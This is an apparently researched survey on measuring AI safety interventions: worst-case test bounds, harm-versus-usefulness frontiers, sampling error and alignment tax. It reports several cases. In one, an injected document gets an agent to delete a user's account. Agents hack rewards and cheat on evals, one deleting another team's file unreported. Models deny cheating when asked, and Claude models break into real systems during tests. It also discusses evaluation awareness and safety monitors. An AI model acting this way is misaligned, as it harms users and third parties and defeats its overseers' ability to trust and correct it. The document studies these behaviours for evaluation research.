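Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools, and prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a model that developers had trained to reject such instructions, and which rejected more than 90% of the attacks on a standard benchmark. Researchers then gave it a tool for deleting user accounts and a retrieved document that asked it to demonstrate the tool on a particular user as part of quality testing. The original model refused, but the trained one carried out attacks of this sort 78% of the time, because they contained none of the words it had learned to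 associate with danger. A chart based on the benchmark would have shown the training as a large gain in safety, even though the original model was safer against the new attacks.

Formally, let $T$ be the set of attacks that the testers tried and $A$ the set of all attacks open to real attackers. Since $T$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{a\in T} p(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} p(a).$$

A test therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case risk. More testing can raise that bound but can't show that the true risk is low. Differential privacy gives an upper bound because its proof covers every snooper, though the real exposure may be far below what ε allows. No comparable guarantee exists for how a large language model will answer an arbitrary prompt, although there have been attempts at one in proposals to limit impermissible information leakage, the forbidden knowledge that a model's answers convey.

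Statistics can't turn the lower bound into an upper bound. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as those 300. The lower bound also applies only to the worst case. In ordinary use hardly anyone is attacking, so the share of harmful answers may be well below the 2.8% that contestants achieved while competing for prizes.

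A weak test usually understates risk most for interventions that developers built with the test's own attacks in mind, which biases comparisons in favor of those interventions. If the test understated every option's risk by the same amount, the comparison between options would still be valid.

### Harm without an attacker

Some harms occur without a hostile user. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what the user had asked and acted to conceal something. The catalogue shows that such incidents happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the tasks on which agents behaved well.

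Gray Swan's tracker reports rates, including one from a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing what the task was for. The benchmark's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the scores of 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was told to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

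The differences at the top of the table are less certain than the decimals suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is too far from that for sampling error to plausibly explain the gap. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurs in. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company would prefer the first model if it never uses its agents for anything like that one scenario, but should avoid it if it uses them for little else.

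A good score on cheating doesn't guarantee a good score on other harms. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, although they cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A model that looks dominated when the safety axis measures only cheating may not be dominated when each harm has its own axis.

These figures compare finished models, which differ in size, training data and other ways, so they can't show what any particular intervention achieved. Measuring that requires testing the same model with and without the intervention. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using an ordinary prompt and two that forbade cheating. The harsher of the two listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. It cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% with almost no extra compute.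 But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more when told not to.

A rate measured on agents working alone can also mislead, so a developer who plans to deploy agents in teams needs to test them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents cheated.

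Li and Zhao point out a harm that refusal tests can't detect. Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy one folder, and one uses a tool that can reach only that folder while the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both comply with a harmless request, so both get full marks on a refusal test. Li and Zhao propose a separate check on whether the authority an action uses lies within the authority the user granted, $\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$, where $A$ now stands for the grant. In the research they draw on, models stayed within the least authority needed, from start to finish, on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests.

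They also argue that training can't teach this kind of restraint, because the text a model reads doesn't contain the user's grant of authority. That seems too strong. In their own account-deletion example, the untrained model refused on the basis of the text alone, so the text must have contained some clue. Their narrower point, that testers should score restraint separately, doesn't depend on this claim.

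### Finding the failures

Harmful runs can be counted only if someone recognises them. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from different models and different denominators, since only the first figure includes failed runs. About 15% of all Kouremetis's runs were passes obtained by cheating, still some 50 times NIST's rate. NIST warned that its figures were detections by its current tool, which might miss cases.

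Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to avoid the problem by planting cheats in the tasks. Because the testers know where each cheat is, a program can reliably detect whether an agent used it, without a human or AI judge. However, the program counts only the planted cheats.

Rare failures are hard to find even when a company searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

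### When the model may know it is a test

Unlike a census file, which stays the same when a statistician measures its disclosure risk, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If it occurs, the test measures the chance of harm in situations that look like tests, but the developer wants to know the chance of harm in situations that don't.

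The error could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that behaves well only when it expects scrutiny will look safer. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that breaks into a company it believes is simulated might not have broken into one it knew was real. If so, an ordinary test, without such a mistake, would overstate the risk of real use.

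Asking a model whether it misbehaved is not much help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Good results on alignment benchmarks are also hard to interpret when a company reports them, because outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the model to game the benchmarks, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

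Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a risk assessment made under these conditions. It covers the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. The argument is a chain of judgments expressed in words. For example, the company considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It also admits that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

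Three METR researchers then reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication.

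Their doubt about the methods matters most for the chart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high, and that the assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After a "low" rating, the chance that the risk is high falls only from 10% to about 7.6%. An assessment is weak evidence if it would probably have given the same result either way.

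Their main reason for agreeing also affects how to interpret R. If the risk is low because the model is weak, the safety interventions account for little of this, and the same interventions on a stronger model could leave much more risk.

More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A safeguard can also be missing for reasons that testing it wouldn't reveal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic revised one of its chemical and biological ratings after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers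 that it hadn't noticed earlier. For risks like these, the operating point should be shown as a wide band on the safety axis.

### Measures of usefulness

Most reported alignment taxes are based on benchmark scores, which are easy to collect and compare but can miss a loss of usefulness. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that the test could barely distinguish them. A damaged model can score almost the same as the original on such a test. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so a reported tax of one point may be noise.

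Scores can also fall without any loss of usefulness. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An intervention that stopped all the cheating and changed nothing else could lower the pass rate by 15 points, more than a third of the total. Subtracting one pass rate from the other would count that drop as an alignment tax, although users would have lost only false reports of success.

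Many tasks have no answer key. For these, researchers show people or AI models two answers and record which one they prefer. A model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, can reflect clarity or tact, which a benchmark does not measure. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, and AI judges can favour their own output. A safety intervention that makes a model flatter users less could therefore make it more useful while lowering its win rate. Judges will mark down refusals of harmless requests, but only if the test includes requests of that kind.

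A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that statements it gives a 70% chance of being true are true 70% of the time. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, but one gives every answer 80% confidence and the other gives every answer 99%. They score equally on an accuracy benchmark, but the second is overconfident by 19 percentage points, and a doctor deciding which answers to check would be worse off with it. If safety training turned the first model into the second, comparing accuracy alone would show no loss of usefulness.

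Researchers can measure fidelity by KL divergence. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original, or reference model, gives answer $y$ to some request, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after the intervention. Then

$$D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

in units called nats. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each half the time. After training, the model gives the first answer 90% of the time. The divergence is

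$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

Accuracy has risen from 50% to 90% if the first answer is correct, but fallen from 50% to 10% if the second is. The divergence is 0.368 in both cases because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them gives 0.511 nats, so a published figure means little unless the researchers state which order they used. The choice of requests matters too. On harmful requests, a large divergence from a model that used to comply may be exactly what the developer wanted. Only divergence on harmless requests could count as lost usefulness, and even that may be an improvement.

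### General and task-specific utility

KL divergence is a general measure of usefulness that covers every kind of change, while a benchmark is specific to a task. An intervention can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Two invented changes to a model illustrate this. The first makes the model open every reply with a greeting that the original model used in half of its replies. The second removes a skill that one request in 1,000 calls for, and that the original model applied successfully on half of those requests.

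| Change to the model | KL divergence, averaged over all requests | Success on the task that needs the rare skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greeting in every reply | 0.69 nats | 50%, as before |
| Rare skill removed | 0.0007 nats | 0% |

The greeting is a thousand times as large a change as the lost skill when measured by KL divergence. Few users would consider it the larger change, and the people who needed the skill certainly wouldn't. A benchmark for that skill would correctly show the lost skill as the larger change, but only if someone had thought to include it.

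Statisticians had worked on this problem for altered datasets. *A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality* (Karr, Kohnen and colleagues, 2006) considers both general measures, such as KL divergence, and measures tied to a particular analysis. One of the latter compares confidence intervals. An analyst estimates the same quantity from the original and the altered data, then calculates what fraction of each interval overlaps with the other. The average of the two fractions is 1 if the intervals coincide and 0 if they just touch. The same calculation works for benchmark scores. If a model's interval was 78–84% before safety training and is 75–81% afterwards, the overlap covers three points of each six-point interval, so the measure is 0.5.

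*Measuring Utility and Information Loss*, part of a practical guide for agencies that anonymise data, gives an example of how much the measures can differ. Anonymising one file raised average income by only about 2%, from 479.8 to 489.6, but raised the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100 in the guide, from 34 to 67. The anonymised file was almost as good as the original for estimating average income, but someone using it to study inequality would have reached a badly wrong conclusion. In a separate example, anonymisation made the estimated pay gap between men and women about 9% larger and cut the estimated effect of a year's education by a third.

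The guide recommends general measures partly because an agency can't list everything people will do with a file, and specific measures where it knows of an important use. The same advice suits AI models. General measures are good at revealing that something has changed, while specific ones are good at showing whether the change matters to anyone. When Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's skill at some AI research tasks, a broad average could have stayed almost level while the model became much less useful to engineers who write kernels.

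### A baseline for each axis

An AI chart needs a separate baseline for each axis, as Li and Li's did. Added harm from misuse is measured against what people could do without the model, and an agent's cheating against how the work would otherwise get done. People cut corners too, so an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs might do so more or less often than the staff it replaces. To find out, testers would have to give people the same tasks.

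The baseline for usefulness is the model without the intervention, run on the same tasks with the same tools. For fidelity, the baseline should be the model immediately before the safety step. Measuring from the raw text predictor would count all the changes that turned the predictor into an assistant as effects of safety training.

The two baselines are two points on the chart. Without the model, added harm and usefulness are both zero, just as an agency that publishes nothing has neither risk nor utility. The unprotected model has its full usefulness and whatever harm it adds. Developers need to measure both harm and usefulness at this second point, because an intervention's benefit is the drop in risk from there. Suppose a filter cuts successful attacks from 60% to 10%, but anyone can find the blocked answers on a search engine in seconds. Added harm is close to zero with or without the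 filter, so the harmless requests it also blocks reduce usefulness with almost no reduction in harm.

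## How is a frontier estimated, and when is one intervention better than another?

To estimate a frontier, testers run an intervention at several strengths and measure residual risk and usefulness at each one. They can vary the strength of a filter by changing its threshold, and the strength of safety training by changing the amount of training or by averaging the weights of the models from before and after it. Each run gives an operating point. The testers discard the dominated points, and the rest are their estimate of the frontier.

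An estimated frontier may rest on very few points. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested rules that restrict AI agents' use of tools at five levels of strictness, with 45 runs at each. The three loosest levels prevented no violations and had the same task success rate, 35.6%, so they count as a single point. The fourth level prevented 59.7% of violations and cut task success to 13.3%. The strictest prevented 68.1% and cut task success to 6.7%, which is three fewer successful runs than at the fourth level. Most of the loss in task success occurred between the third and fourth levels, so testing more settings there would have been most informative.

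A stricter setting can also be both less safe and less useful. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compared methods that choose a tool for an agent or abstain. One method succeeded on 57.9% of all requests and did something unsafe on 0.81%. Its cautious version succeeded on 37.6% and did something unsafe on 0.88%, so it was dominated. The cautious version acted on 43% of requests instead of 74%, but most of the requests it dropped were safe. The paper describes its results as sampled operating points, not a proven frontier. The same caveat applies to any frontier found by testing, since somebody may later find a better option.

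*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. Its training runs fell roughly along a line, with helpfulness dropping as safety rose (R² = 0.77), and training for both goals at once only produced another point on that line. But some of the models that supplied the training data scored highly on both measures by gathering information and then offering the user clear options without taking action. The line therefore describes what this kind of training achieved, and the frontier lies beyond it.

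### Comparing two methods

In the invented examples below, usefulness is again the number of harmless requests, out of 100, that the model answers well, and harm is the share of harmful requests it answers. Suppose testers tune a filter and a form of safety training so that each reaches the same three levels of harm.

| Harm | Usefulness with the filter | Usefulness with safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
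| 8% | 92 | 88 |
| 5% | 85 | 85 |
| 2% | 66 | 78 |

The curves cross at 5%. Testing both methods only at 8% would make the filter look better, while testing both only at 2% would make the training look better. Testing the filter at 8% and the training at 2% would show that neither point dominates the other, which doesn't help in choosing a method. With full curves, testers can compare usefulness at equal harm, or harm at equal usefulness. One method is better overall only if it is better at every level a developer might want to use. Testers also have to put equal effort into tuning both methods, because a badly chosen learning rate can make good safety training look dominated.

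*StepSafe* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind between two monitors, AI systems that watch an agent's steps and can stop it. At its default setting, the StepSafe monitor let 27.6% of attacks succeed and had a utility score of 80.0. Its developers then retrained it with a larger reward for correctly letting harmless steps continue, which raised attack success to 32.4% and utility to 84.3. Another monitor, StepGuard, let 32.7% of attacks succeed and had a utility of 78.5, so the retrained StepSafe was 5.8 points more useful at nearly equal attack success. StepSafe's default setting already dominates StepGuard, so the second setting wasn't needed to rank the published results. But the comparison includes only one setting of StepGuard, and a stricter StepGuard could still have higher utility than StepSafe at, say, 15% attack success.

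### Mixtures

A developer can also combine two options by using each for some of the requests. Suppose option A has a usefulness of 90 and harm of 8%, option B has 80 and 3%, and option C has 84 and 6%. None of the three dominates another. If the developer sends a random share $w$ of requests to A and the rest to B, the averages are

$$\text{usefulness} = 80 + 10w, \qquad \text{harm} = (3 + 5w)\%.$$

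At $w = 0.5$ the mixture has a usefulness of 85 and a harm of 5.5%, which beats C on both axes. Any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 does at least as well as C on both. If mixtures are allowed, the frontier includes the straight line between A and B, and C lies below it.

But the average assumes that each attacker tries only once. Suppose an attacker can resend a request, A and B each treat a repeated request the same way every time, and A also answers every harmful request that B answers. Then 3% of harmful requests always work on the mixture, and another 5% work whenever they reach A.

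| Option | Usefulness | Harm after one attempt | Harm after two attempts | Harm after many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| B | 80 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| C | 84 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| A and B, half the time each | 85 | 5.5% | 6.75% | almost 8% |

After two attempts, the mixture is already more harmful than C. After many attempts, it is about as harmful as A and less useful. If A and B have different weaknesses, the mixture can be more harmful than A, with harm approaching 11%, because a request then succeeds if it works on either one.

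Ordinary users can retry too, which raises the mixture's usefulness towards A's, but an attacker is likely to be more persistent than someone with a question about vaccines. The developer could permanently assign each account to A or B, so an attacker would need a second account to benefit from retrying. Mixtures are safer for harms without an attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, because nobody is trying to find the weaker option.

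### Weighted sums

A common way to rank options is to combine the two axes into one score, such as usefulness minus λ times harm, where λ is the number of points of usefulness one would give up to avoid one percentage point of harm. At λ = 2, A scores 90 − 16 = 74, B scores 80 − 6 = 74 and C scores 84 − 12 = 72. A beats C whenever λ is below 3, and B beats C whenever λ is above 4/3, so C is not the best option at any value of λ, even though no single option dominates it.

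On a chart, options with equal scores lie on a straight line. The option with the best score is the first point this line touches as it slides in from the useful, harmless corner. The line can touch A or B, but it can't reach C, which sits in a dent between them. A weighted sum therefore misses every part of a frontier that curves inward. This doesn't matter if the developer can safely mix A and B, because the mixture is better than C. But if attackers can retry, C may be the right choice. With a 6% limit on harm, for example, C is the most useful option allowed.

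Tchebycheff scoring solves this problem, as the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) explains. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best value on each axis, here a usefulness of 90 and harm of 3%. Each option's score is its largest weighted shortfall from that point, and the lowest score is best. If a point of harm counts twice as much as a point of usefulness, A has a weighted shortfall of 10 on harm, B has one of 10 on usefulness, and C has one of 6 on both. C therefore ranks first, although it ranked last in the weighted sum at the same exchange rate. A developer can find any point on the frontier by varying the weights.

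Sometimes the choice of score hardly matters. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Tchebycheff scoring to search for better harnesses, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. Early in its search on a test of secure coding, two harnesses were undominated. By the end, one harness was best on both measures, so any sensible score would have ranked it first.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare whole frontiers with one number, the hypervolume, which is an area when there are two axes. They choose a reference point that is bad on both axes, draw a rectangle from it to each point on the frontier, and measure the area that the rectangles cover together. If the reference point is a usefulness of 70 and harm of 10%, A and B cover an area of 90. C raises this to 98 by filling in part of the dent, whereas a dominated point adds no area.

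The choice of reference point can determine which option has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point just given, A alone covers 20 × 2 = 40 and B alone covers 10 × 7 = 70. With a reference point at 20% harm, A covers 20 × 12 = 240 and B covers 10 × 17 = 170. Someone who publishes only a hypervolume has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, how much weight to give the risky end of the chart.

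Other single scores lose as much information. In *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), a language model has to hint at a secret word so that an ally recognises the hint and an opponent can't guess the word. The combined score multiplies utility by one minus leakage for each hint. With step-by-step reasoning, the open model Gemma 3 27B had a utility of 83 and a leakage of 48. When it rewrote its own hints, utility fell to 63 and leakage to 26. The combined scores were almost the same, at 39 and 41, despite the large differences in utility and leakage. Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimises agents for accuracy, safety and the amount of text they process, reports results separately for 17 domains because the overall chart doesn't show on which of these three measures each rival method does worse.

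### Finding a frontier automatically

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Avent, González and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, addressed this problem for machine learning with differential privacy. Private training limits how much each record can affect the model and adds noise. The developer chooses that limit and the amount of noise, as well as settings such as the learning rate, the number of records in each training step and the number of passes through the data. Most of these settings affect both privacy and accuracy, so no single setting controls the strength of the privacy protection.

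DPareto is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose what to test next. It first tests some random settings and fits a statistical model that predicts ε and accuracy for untested ones, with an estimate of uncertainty. Each candidate's score is the probability that it would improve the frontier, multiplied by the hypervolume it would add if the prediction were right. DPareto tests the candidate with the highest score, updates the model and repeats.

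Avent and colleagues tried this on a dataset for predicting income and on images of handwritten digits. On the income data, 256 settings chosen by DPareto gave a frontier similar to that from 1,500 random ones. Grid search, which tests evenly spaced combinations, did worse even with 1,024. They also split their random settings into 19 batches of 256 and compared each batch's hypervolume with DPareto's. DPareto's advantage ranged from 0.16 to 0.44, depending on the type of model, and all three 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The reference point was an ε of 10 and an error rate of 100%, which makes the largest possible area 10, so the gains were only a few percent of the maximum. Avent and colleagues ran DPareto only once for each type of model, so the intervals don't account for variation between its runs.

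The frontiers were useful for comparing designs. On the digits, two neural networks performed about equally when privacy was weak, but the one with two smaller layers was much better when privacy was strong. Avent and colleagues also trained the model several times at each setting and drew separate frontiers from the best and worst runs. These two frontiers were furthest apart under strong privacy, where training adds the most noise.

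Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, simplify the search by fixing the privacy level and tuning the other settings for the highest accuracy. Each such search gives one point on the frontier. They then fit an S-shaped curve to a few of these points, which avoids mapping the whole frontier when the developer needs only one setting. For a simple classifier they derive the curve as

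$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-C\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the data. Accuracy rises from 50%, a coin flip, towards 100%.

The S shape appears only if ε is on a logarithmic scale, as in their charts. Part of the curve then bends inward, and a weighted sum will miss that part. On a linear scale the whole curve bends outward, so a weighted sum can reach all of it. Changing an axis's scale never changes which points are dominated, but it can change which points a weighted sum can reach and which frontier has the larger hypervolume. The same applies to plotting attack success on a logarithmic scale.

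The search is harder in AI safety because developers can't calculate residual risk from the settings, as they can with ε. They have to estimate it by testing, so both coordinates of every point are uncertain.

### Sampling error

A test score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those that testers could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

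$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. So even if an intervention doesn't change accuracy, the scores before and after it can easily differ by up to 5 points by chance.

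Testers can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out. If the models differ on a share $d$ of the questions and the true difference is close to zero, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Pairing suits safety interventions particularly well, because two versions of one model usually agree on most questions. If they disagree on 5% of 500 questions, or 25 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1 point, and the confidence interval shrinks to about 2 points either way. If the original model is right on 17 of those 25 and the modified model on the other 8, the measured tax is 1.8 points, which could be chance. If the split is 18 to 7, the tax is 2.2 points, which probably isn't chance.

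Small differences in harm are even harder to measure. The mixture of A and B had half a percentage point less harm than C. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with independent samples, testers would need about 34,000 harmful requests for each option. With 500 requests for each, they could tell A from B but not whether the mixture was better than C.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one (1.34 points against 0.44). A safety test with ten rewordings of each harmful request has the same problem, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling questions together with all their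 rewordings. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language model tests are 40 to 60% too small.

Randomness in the answers adds further noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, notes that the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Lowering it further requires more questions.

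### Picking the best of many

Noise distorts a frontier more when testers try many settings and keep the best. Suppose they test 20 identical settings, each with a true usefulness of 80 and a true harm of 6%, using separate samples of 500 harmless and 500 harmful requests for each setting. On average, the highest usefulness score will be about 83 and the lowest harm score about 4%. Typically, three or four of the 20 points will be undominated. By definition, the more useful of these points will also be more harmful, so the chart will appear to show a trade-off among identical settings.

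The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of requests and then measure the chosen ones on fresh requests. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned a random forest, a standard type of classifier, on credit records. They measured precision (how many of the cases it flags are correct) and recall (how many of the true cases it flags). As they increased the number of settings from 200 to 500, the hypervolume on the data used for choosing rose from 0.643 to 0.656, but some of the chosen settings were dominated on fresh data.

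Feurer and colleagues object to dropping those settings and drawing a new frontier from the rest, because this uses the fresh data to choose, and a developer could already have picked one of the settings that later failed. They draw two frontiers instead. The optimistic one keeps the chosen settings that do best on the fresh data, and the pessimistic one keeps those that do worst. Searching 500 settings instead of 200 made the result less dependable, raising the optimistic hypervolume from 0.627 to 0.638 but lowering the pessimistic one from 0.606 to 0.572.

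According to a theoretical result in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), a frontier measured on enough data will include a close approximation to every option on the true frontier. It may also wrongly include options that are close to the true frontier on only some axes.

Avent and colleagues didn't take this precaution. They scored each setting on a test set and used the same scores to guide the search and to draw the final frontier, which probably made the frontier look somewhat better than it was. Random search had the same advantage, so the bias matters less for their comparison of search methods than for the accuracy a developer should expect.

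Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, applied a similar search to language models. They tuned systems that answer questions using passages looked up in documents, aiming for low cost, short delay, helpfulness and "safety", which here means that the passages support the answer. They ran each search with five random seeds, trying 50 settings each time. Bayesian optimisation found frontiers with larger hypervolumes than random sampling did on both financial and medical questions, but no setting was optimal for both subjects.

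They did set aside test questions, but only 20 for finance and 43 for medicine. A pass-or-fail score of 80% on 20 questions has a 95% interval of about 17 points either way. Their graded scores should be less noisy, but differences of a few points between settings would still mean little. Their published procedure also redraws the frontier on the test questions and selects the final settings from it, which Feurer and colleagues warn against.

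*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), a study of filters for biology assistants, was more careful. A setting passed only if it interfered with at most 20% of legitimate requests and interfered more with risky requests than with similar harmless ones. Mahato tried 22 thresholds on each of six combinations of model and filter, and widened the confidence bounds to allow for the number of attempts. Two combinations passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The filters contributed little to this result, because the model's own refusals separated risky from harmless requests at least as well without them.

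Mahato then ran the two chosen settings, unchanged, on 104 new pairs of harmless and harmful questions. The settings interfered with 40% and 30% of the harmless ones. Luck in choosing the thresholds probably doesn't explain this, because the bounds allowed for it and the same settings had interfered with under 4% of held-out questions from the original source. The new harmless questions were harder to tell from harmful ones than the ordinary research questions used to set the thresholds. Testing on fresh data corrects for lucky choices, but a frontier still applies only to the kind of requests used to measure it.

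## How much capability does safety training cost, and how was that measured?

Studies of safety training rarely draw a whole frontier. Most researchers test a model before and after the training and report the difference in benchmark scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

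where θ stands for the model's weights and Φ for its score on a set of general tests. A positive value is a loss and a negative value is a gain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the same difference but count every gain as zero. An average of such figures over many models will be above zero even if the training does nothing and the scores vary only by chance. Wang and colleagues define the tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which answers by definition a question that needs an experiment.

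The formula doesn't specify which tests go into Φ or what else may have changed between the two models. Much of the disagreement over the size of the tax comes from those two choices.

### Early results

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reduced InstructGPT's benchmark losses by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that RLHF made small models worse on many tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that as a model's reward rose during RLHF, it lost more of its skill at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. Of the remedies they tried, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best.

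### Reasoning models and their safety data

Some of the largest recent capability losses are in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the data five times. They tried two datasets, which differ in the reasoning before each refusal. DirectRefusal always uses the sentence "I should not answer this question!", while SafeChain uses a long passage that considers the particular request.

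| Model | Average on three maths and science tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more capable and much less safe. DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at maths and science than the chat model it came from. The quality of the data may be the cause, since training on thousands of one-sentence trains of thought may teach a model to stop reasoning. But brevity may not fully explain the loss, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off between safety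 and capability.

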